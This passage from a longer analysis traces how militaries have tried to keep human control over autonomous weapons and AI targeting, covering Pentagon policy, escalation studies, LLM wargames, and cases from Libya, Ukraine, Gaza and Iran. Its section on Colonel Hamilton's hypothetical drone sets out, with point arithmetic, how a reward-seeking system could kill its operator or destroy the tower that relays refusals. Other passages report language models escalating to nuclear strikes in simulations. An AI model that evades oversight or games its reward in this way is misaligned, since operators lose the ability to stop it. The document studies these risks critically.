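The ICRC had previously concentrated on describing the kind of human control that weapons required, but in May 2021 it called for new binding rules. It recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people could not sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended ruling out the use of autonomous weapons against people. For the remaining weapons, it proposed limits on target, duration, area and scale, and requirements for human supervision and a way to intervene.

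The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons built on the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. It would apply most clearly to a weapon that kept learning after launch, since nobody could have tested the version that fired. The ICRC did not specify how much prediction was "sufficient". A weapon using a network with fixed weights might be predictable enough to search for warships in an empty stretch of sea but not in a busy strait.

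### The 2023 directive

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, it cited changes in the department and the world, and its requirement that directives be renewed periodically. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense.

Three weeks later the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration covers military AI in general, not only weapons, and is not legally binding. The United States revised the text that November, and more than 40 states had endorsed it by the end of the month. The table compares the two versions of the directive and gives the matching parts of the revised declaration.

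| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Same wording | Personnel take appropriate care and receive training, including on automation bias |
| Seizure | "Loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "Unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" | No separate clause |
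| Standard of proof | Testing and training must "ensure" that weapons work as expected | They must "provide sufficient confidence" | Rigorous testing within defined uses |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints | Explicit, well-defined uses |
| Transparency | Operators can see the system's status | Also requires technology and data that relevant staff can audit and explain | Methods, data and design that relevant staff can understand and audit |
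| Updates | Regression tests after changes | Testing by the best available means, monitoring in service, and fast reprogramming | Checks that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features |
| Unintended behaviour | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Same, plus the "governable" principle | Safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate |
| Major modifications | No detailed rule on repeating the senior review | New review if algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses |

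The limit on area closes a gap in the 2012 text. Scharre (2023) writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". However, the directive sets no maximum area and does not specifically limit ammunition or the number of identical weapons in use at once.

Scharre thought the most significant clarification was the new definition of a "specific target group", which an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. The term covers a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. A munition sent to find any rocket launcher in a valley is therefore clearly an autonomous weapon, so its developers cannot avoid senior review by arguing that the operator chose the type of target.

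Other changes loosened the policy. Supervised defensive weapons could now be exempt from senior review even if no crew was nearby, as long as they targeted equipment and not people. They could defend an installation from a distance or protect an uncrewed vehicle. Their operators therefore depended more on a radio link to stop the weapons, which was the weakness Scharre had identified in 2016.

The 2023 text also omitted the 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after losing contact. Under the new text, a weapon intended to do this would have an autonomous mode. Officials could approve it, though it would need senior review unless it qualified for an exemption.

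The deputy defence secretary could still waive the senior review in urgent cases, but any one of the reviewing officials could now request a waiver, instead of all three together. The waiver clause also no longer exempted the legal assessment from being waived. This probably matters less than it appears to, because another part of the directive requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

### Did removing "control" change the policy?

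Human Rights Watch objected that the new directive had removed several references to "control", a word that American diplomats had resisted in UN talks. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. "Interfering" describes more clearly what a hacker does. The old text's shorter phrase, "loss of control of the system", could also cover a machine that stopped obeying its own operators, but the governable principle now covers that case as unintended behaviour.

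Human Rights Watch also criticised the replacement of "ensure" with "sufficient confidence", which it correctly called weaker. But no amount of testing can ensure that a learned system will work against an enemy who adapts, and the new wording reflects this. It would be more reassuring with a numerical threshold. The Department of Defense told its under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but put none in the directive, so a developer with 300 clean trials and one with 12,000 could both claim sufficient confidence.

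Their third dispute concerned the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 text referred to force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the new definition would leave out harm to civilians from damage to nearby infrastructure. The Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. Both were partly right, because the new wording adds attacks that miss, such as a missile fired at a friendly aircraft, but drops minor damage to things nobody aimed at. Both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, so Human Rights Watch's example could still count if the harm were serious enough.

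Pentagon officials said throughout that the basic policy had not changed. Horowitz called the 2012 approach sound before the revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He told DefenseScoop that the new text offered "clarifications and refinements" (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Garamone (2023) reported for the department's news service that the core of the policy remained unchanged, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

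The revised policy kept the same standard of human judgment and contained no ban, which supports the officials' account. But the revision made the policy easier to use. It created a working group to advise developers and prepare cases for review, specified where developers should send requests, and included a flowchart. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought this would help weapons get through a previously unclear process. Human Rights Watch worried about the same effect, since a clear route to approval can speed up development as well as improve oversight.

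### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused it permission to attack. According to the society's summary of the talk, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from its objective, and when its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the refusals.

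The story described reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones raise its score. JASON had cited a program that learned 43 old Atari video games this way, from only the pixels on the screen, and outplayed people at about half of them. Designers don't have to tell such a program how to play, and it may raise its score by a method they never considered.

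The drone might act this way because disobeying can earn it more points. If it finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids attacks on three, it scores 70 by obeying and 100 by killing the operator and attacking all ten. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers the second score to 50, so obeying becomes the better choice. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so the drone can still score 100 that way. Its trainers could remove this incentive by awarding points only for sites the operator had approved, provided they thought of this before the drone acted.

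The story spread worldwide in early June as an account of a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The reaction showed that the public and experts understood loss of control differently. Many headlines described the drone as having turned on its master. AI researchers recognised the familiar problem of a badly designed score, which can arise without any hostility or will. Some critics also found the scenario contrived, since the simulation would have had to let the drone attack its own operator and still collect points for forbidden strikes. The Air Force's urgent concern was whether the test had happened.

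After the correction, the story was no longer evidence about military drones, but its reasoning still held. Wiener had made a similar argument about war games in 1960, and a real program had already shown the same fault on a harmless task. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game. Because its score rewarded hitting bonus targets, it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same ones repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

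A boat going in circles is a far less serious failure than a drone attacking its operator, and in 2023 no public evidence showed a weapon resisting control in this way. But Hamilton's thought experiment did show a weakness in the Pentagon's remedy of deactivating a drone that shows unintended behaviour. An operator can do this only while the communications link works, and the imaginary drone had learned to destroy the tower that carried the signal.

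## Speed, rivalry and escalation, 2015–2026

Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone went wrong because its scoring was badly designed. Leaders can also lose control of escalation when two systems are well designed, because of how the systems respond to each other.

Rivalry was part of this fear from the start. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, warning that if one major military power pressed ahead, an arms race would be almost inevitable. A country that expects its rivals to build faster weapons has a reason to build its own. Once both sides have them, each also has a reason to remove any human decision that slows its weapons.

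### Two patrols in a strait

Suppose countries A and B each patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. Relations are tense, but neither government wants a war. Both navies have programmed their boats to return fire within two seconds, because the enemy might sink a boat that waited for an officer's permission.

A boat in patrol A mistakes sunlight flashing off a wave for a rocket launch, and the patrol fires ten shots. Two seconds later patrol B, which really is under attack, fires back. Patrol A is now under attack too, and nothing its sensors detect from then on would reveal that the fight began by mistake. Officers on both sides receive the same accurate report that the enemy is shooting at them.

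What happens next depends on how hard each side hits back. Suppose A's software fires two shots for every one it receives, while B's fires 0.4. B answers the first ten shots with four, A answers those with eight, and B answers with about three. Each time the exchange returns to A, its number of shots has changed by a factor of:

2 × 0.4 = 0.8

The fight therefore dies down. If B's software fired 0.6 shots for every one it received, the factor would be:

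2 × 0.6 = 1.2

A full round takes four seconds, so if an officer needed a minute to check the first report, 15 rounds would pass and the report would be out of date. By then, A's salvo would have shrunk to 10 × 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.4 shots in the first case, which is effectively none. In the second case, it would have grown to 10 × 1.2¹⁵ ≈ 154 shots, if A had that much ammunition.

B's engineers could test both settings and find nothing wrong, since their boats always return less fire than they receive. Whether the fight grows depends on the product of the two navies' settings, and each navy keeps its own setting secret. Real forces would also escalate by bringing in other weapons, such as shore-based missile batteries, so the boats' ammunition would not necessarily limit the fighting.

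Two booksellers' pricing programs did much the same thing in 2011. According to the biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed the listings on Amazon, one program set its price for an out-of-print textbook at 0.9983 times the other's, while the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent per round. The price reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in.

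### From flash crash to "flash war"

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who studies arms control, and Frank Sauer, the political scientist who later compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones, wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They used the textbook as a small example of what might happen between two armed swarms, and made a more serious comparison with the "flash crash" in the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

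That afternoon, a large automated order to sell stock-market futures set off rapid selling by other trading programs. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. According to the regulators' investigation, a five-second pause in trading helped stop the fall. The Chicago exchange's computers triggered the pause automatically, and buyers returned when trading resumed.

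Paul Scharre called the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war". In Foreign Policy (2018), he noted that regulators use circuit breakers to suspend trading in a stock whose price moves too quickly, but that battlefields "lack these fail-safes". An exchange can see every trade and stop everyone at once. Altmann and Sauer likewise noted that states have no common authority to enforce a pause. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades after the flash crash.

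The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has nevertheless proposed circuit breakers as a model for military AI. A country could build one into its own forces, for example by making its boats stop after two exchanges until an officer allows them to continue. In the strait, B could end the growth alone by lowering its setting from 0.6 to 0.4. But a trading halt affects all traders equally, whereas B could lose its boats if it paused alone while A was attacking on purpose.

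Rules meant to prevent a first shot carry less risk, because a boat that keeps its distance is less likely to be misread. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a table-top game about American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The experts who played it concluded that the United States should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected or broke them, according to Breaking Defense.

### Why rivals would give up the pause

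Altmann and Sauer argued that swarms operating close together would have only a fraction of a second to check a false alarm, whereas Cold War officers had minutes. Each side might also fear losing its weapons if it did not use them immediately. Nobody could rehearse such an encounter, because that would require the enemy's software and cooperation.

Some experts expected competition to make control harder to keep. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. Paul Scharre described the same pressure in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, saying that each side has to go faster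 to keep up with the other.

Altmann and Sauer also thought swarms would make deliberate attacks more tempting, because swarms are cheap, hard to stop and put no pilots at risk. If swarms could find submarines or damage warning radars, a nuclear power might fear losing its ability to retaliate even before any attack. They considered an agreement to keep rival swarms apart, but doubted that states would give up so much military capability. They preferred a ban, with tamper-resistant recorders in weapons to show investigators whether a person had been in control, though the recorders could at best identify violators after the fighting.

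In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird described how an adversary could misread the purpose of an attack. In his example, NATO swarms attack Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help drive back an invasion. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same radars and command posts, so Moscow might think that NATO was preparing to disarm it. Laird also worried that if a general reduced attacks to make room for talks, a system programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to advance.

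Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette: Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority* (CNAS, 2018) for the national security community. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, supported the report. Danzig expected complex new technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", so his definition of loss of control included malfunction and seizure as well as runaway escalation.

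Danzig attributed the risk of losing control to competition as well as to the machines. Armed forces seek superiority partly to deter attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. New weapons also spread, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money for safety. He therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk, and wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems. He judged that keeping humans in the loop was "of little and declining benefit".

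His prediction that the American security establishment would lose control on several occasions is hard to disprove, because it covers almost any serious accident. His advice about opponents is more specific, and the two patrols illustrate it well. Patrol B benefits if patrol A has better sensors, because A will not fire the first ten shots if it can tell sunlight from a rocket.

### A war game and two sets of simulations

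No war is known to have started because autonomous systems escalated a crisis too quickly, so researchers have relied on wargames. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players could choose different autonomous settings for their forces, and the speed of those forces led to unintended escalation. The wargame was exploratory, and the report recommends trying more scenarios. It gives a plausible example of such escalation but cannot show how likely it is.

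The players also used the autonomous settings to signal resolve. Handing control to a machine can make a threat more believable, because the leader is less able to back down. Some leaders might therefore reduce their own control on purpose, and better sensors would not prevent them from doing so.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues replaced human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each simulation had eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model, and lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a neutral start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, making 150 simulations.

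They scored actions by severity:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping the status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear strike | 60 |

The average score for GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral situation, where nobody had attacked anyone. Nuclear strikes made up 0.21 per cent of its actions there, an average of 1.2 strikes per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any situation. GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, averaged about 20 strikes per simulation in the neutral situation. All five models tended to build up their armed forces, and none showed a statistically significant move towards de-escalation.

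The differences between models suggest that training matters a great deal. But Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the instructions could affect the results. They had also given some of the countries conflicting aims.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in longer crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

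At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Models threatened larger, strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), an announcement by King's College London, gave 95 per cent as the figure for nuclear threats rather than use. After one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

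Payne also simulated accidents: the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action and told only that model about the mistake. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule turned into all-out war. These two cases most resemble the patrols in the strait, because the result went beyond what either side had chosen. But Payne set the chance of an accident, so they do not show how often real forces would make such mistakes.

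GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which ran up to 1,000, was 900 in those games and 175 in games without a deadline. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, a defence ministry that ran only the games without a deadline would have wrongly judged the model to be restrained.

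### What simulated decisions can show

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reported a smaller test with a different result. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. At first the countries avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after the researchers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

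League and Dawson suggested that escalation might come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They could not be sure, because they had only a few runs of each version and had changed more than one feature of Payne's design. Payne's records offer some support for the idea, since Claude's justification for one nuclear threat cited its role as the aggressor and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again.

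This explanation is not very reassuring for armed forces, because they normally give their planners objectives. An AI adviser that escalates only when told to win could still be dangerous in military planning, the job it was bought for.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use war games to study nuclear crises, offered another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They pointed out that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. The Decoder reported that Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, had told Politico that AI seemed to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation", and that her team did not really know why.

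Panda and Reddie also argued that games between models show how models behave, not how people behave in a crisis. Running more games does not solve this, since every run of one model will repeat the same bias. League and Dawson proposed testing their explanation against the others with only a few hundred runs of a single model and scenario, separately varying the goals and the way players choose moves.

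None of these language-model experiments tested speed directly. The models took turns and had as much time as they needed, so the results cannot show whether two patrols would start a war within a minute. The results are more useful for judging a model that advises a commander. Rivera and colleagues warned that busy leaders might follow such advice with little thought, which would leave them only nominally in control of the war.

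### Reasons to doubt a flash war

Commanders have reason to keep people involved because they do not want to lose a war they did not order. Altmann and Sauer acknowledged another reason, the risk of rapid friendly fire. Governments also value political control over their forces, and an officer who let software start a war would probably damage their own career. This caution might not last against an enemy who gained a real advantage from speed.

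Automation can also allow more time to decide, because a machine can hold its fire at its own risk, as Arkin had argued. In the strait, both navies could have programmed their boats to hold fire through the first ten shots against them and report back, and accepted the loss of some hardware.

There is some evidence that leaders treat the loss of a drone as less serious than the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But he made that decision hours after the drone was lost. If the navies' software returns fire within two seconds of an attack on a boat, leaders will have no chance to decide beforehand whether the loss justifies risking a war.

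Uncrewed weapons can make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on how a government programs them. Governments may also be tempted to send them where they would not risk a crew, creating more encounters that could go wrong.

### Chinese views of uncontrolled escalation

Chinese writers have also described the problem of speed, though not always as something to avoid. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania reported that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds, forcing commanders to give machines a larger role. In 2001, Thomas Adams had made a similar forecast about American weapons. If each side believes that the other will automate, that belief can help make the forecast come true.

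Chinese officials were more openly worried about accidents. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who had met some of them, wrote in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that they feared AI would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely. One official thought AI might also lower the threshold for military action, because attackers would risk fewer of their own people.

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW, asking major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and warning of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflict. The request suited China, which was trying to catch up with the United States, but the concern may still have been sincere. China's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon was a bigger obstacle to addressing these risks. It excluded any weapon that people could stop, so it would not have covered either patrol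 in the strait.

### Pledges on nuclear weapons

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had created, delivered its final report. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work was vice-chairman. The commission warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation, but it opposed a global ban, partly because nobody could verify one. It wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also proposed talks about "escalation tripwires", automatic limits similar to circuit breakers that would stop a conflict from growing without human approval.

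Governments took up the nuclear proposal more readily than the tripwires. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the information leaders rely on, which was false in the Cold War alarms.

The United States included similar wording in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it from the version that other countries endorsed that November. A non-binding document from a summit on military AI in Seoul included the wording again in September 2024, but China did not endorse the document. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

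This was the first such understanding between the two countries, and it was narrower than the earlier promise. It mentioned the decision but not the information behind it, and had no means of verification. It also did not cover conventional weapons, so neither navy in the strait would have violated it, even though a clash involving such weapons might lead to a nuclear decision.

In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but most nuclear-armed states did not support it. At the summit series' February 2026 meeting in Spain, neither the United States nor China joined the final declaration.

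American officials and analysts continued to support human authority over nuclear weapons while seeking faster decisions. As head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making but keep it subordinate to humans. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, which quotes his testimony, argues for using language models to study how an enemy might respond during a crisis. Advice from language models would need careful testing before use, given how readily Payne's models escalated.

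NTI (2025), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reported concern among its advisers that keeping a human in the loop of nuclear decisions might be "necessary but insufficient".

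## Human approval of targets in recent wars, 2020–2026

Recent wars have also raised doubts about how much a human in the loop achieves in conventional attacks. An early report from Libya concerned drones that may have attacked with no human in the loop. In most later cases a person approved the target, and people argued about how much difference that made.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops, who had besieged Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous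 Weapon Systems*, a case study for teachers of the law of war, includes the key passage.

The panel did not establish that a machine had killed someone on its own, although many news stories treated the incident as the first such killing. Al-Monitor (2021) noted that the panel did not specify whether the autonomous weapons had killed anyone. The panel attributed "significant casualties" to the uncrewed aircraft and the autonomous weapons together. It also described the drones' programming but not which mode they flew in that day, and KPBS (2021) reported that operators can fly the Kargu-2 manually. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

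Specialists described the Kargu-2 episode in Libya more cautiously than the headlines did. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, called it a "possible use" of autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* opened by announcing the age of autonomous warfare, then added, "Or so it would seem." Flight records might have shown whether the drone operated autonomously. Altmann and Sauer proposed tamper-resistant recorders for this purpose in 2017, but no treaty requires them.

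Even a confirmed case would have been evidence only for the earlier framing of lost control as delegated judgment, not as malfunction. Nobody alleged that the drones had struck the wrong people. If they selected their own targets, they apparently selected the soldiers their users wanted to hit.

### Ukrainian drones that finish an attack alone

Most of Ukraine's small attack drones carry a camera, and a pilot watching the video steers them into the target by radio. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out the signal within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block it, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Frontline operators said that most missions had a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the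 American research organisation CSIS.

Ukrainian companies responded to jamming with "last-mile" guidance. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and locks onto it before the drone comes within the jammer's range. Software on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. CSIS reported that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that a unit might need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are probably best read as estimates, since the study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment.

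AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones, of which only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. By November 2025, increased jamming had made pilots depend on AI guidance, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). One pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it.

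The software usually controls the drone only briefly. Breaking Defense put the autonomous part of the flight at the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in about 4 to 36 seconds. By contrast, a Harpy can search for hours. The operator still decides whether to attack and which object to attack. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) also found that drones with machine learning needed people to identify targets and to retrain the software for new surroundings. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a drone that attacks only the vehicle its pilot has picked is semi-autonomous.

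A Ukrainian pilot whose link to the drone has failed cannot call off the strike, even if a closer view would have shown that the targeted truck was an ambulance. An American crew over Serbia in 1999 was able to turn its bomb away from an apparent church with three seconds left. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that jammed radio links would end human control over the decision to fire. In Ukraine, jamming has mostly left people that decision but taken away their ability to steer the drone or abort the strike.

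That could change without a new aircraft. ZIR, one of the Ukrainian companies that CSIS described, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that recognises tanks, infantry, civilian cars and other objects from a kilometre away. The company aims to build a drone that searches a set zone and attacks what it finds there, which would be an autonomous weapon. Russia has developed a drone, the V2U, that can still target after losing contact with its operator, according to *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM).

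### Lavender and the twenty-second check

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described one called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI that generated targets, according to the article as republished by Progressive Hub.

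Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with the militants in its data. That data also included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. The officers said they knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. Fortune (2024) summarised these claims but said it could not verify them.

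In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the person was male. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen that person. Common Dreams quoted the same source, identified only as B., as saying that a person had to verify the target for "just a few seconds".

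Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 people as targets in less than 21 hours. If the reported error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people would not have been militants. Checking that each target was male would catch some of the wrongly listed women but none of the wrongly listed men. If the officers' accounts are accurate, this human control was almost purely nominal.

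The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers used AI but said that the data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a statement to The Guardian, it denied using an AI system to identify militants and described the Lavender software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It did not deny that Lavender existed, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*.

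Both sides agreed that a human approved the targets, so the military's main defence does not address the main accusation. An advisory system can determine who is killed if its users nearly always take the advice. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would be much better evidence than either side's description, but nobody outside the military has seen them. If a tenth of the names were wrong and officers rejected almost none, their approval added very little.

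The +972 article also quoted an earlier book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, who complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. A commander who wants more targets sees a slow human check as a fault to engineer away, but the slowness is what makes the check useful to someone worried about nominal control.

### Maven and the school in Minab

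The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because planners can prepare strikes long in advance and many teams can work at once.

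On that first day two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

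Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that month, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised these findings, but its headline overstated AI's role, since the officials had named AI as one cause among several. Newsweek reported that officials also blamed ignored warnings.

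Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may be true in a narrow sense. If Maven correctly processed an old record that listed the site as military, it did not malfunction, and the error would lie in the record and the decision to trust it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot say how much each cause contributed.

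The explanations also overlap more than they appear to. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are out of date. Officers who compare every target with a recent photograph and catch nine of the ten errors would approve one bad target. If they use the same old photographs that produced the list, they will approve all ten, however careful they are. A human check helps only when it uses information the machine did not already use. In June 1980, American officers recognized that a missile alarm was false because NORAD's own sensors showed nothing.

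US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The new software could help if it compares old records with recent images and flags features such as a playground, but officers might also trust it too readily. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the Minab school strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

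Supporters of AI targeting say that it makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after its introduction, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so this does not prove that the software caused the increase. The lack of evidence that Maven reduced harm is a stronger reply to the claim of greater accuracy, because such evidence ought to exist by now if the claim is true.

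### From the weapon to the attack

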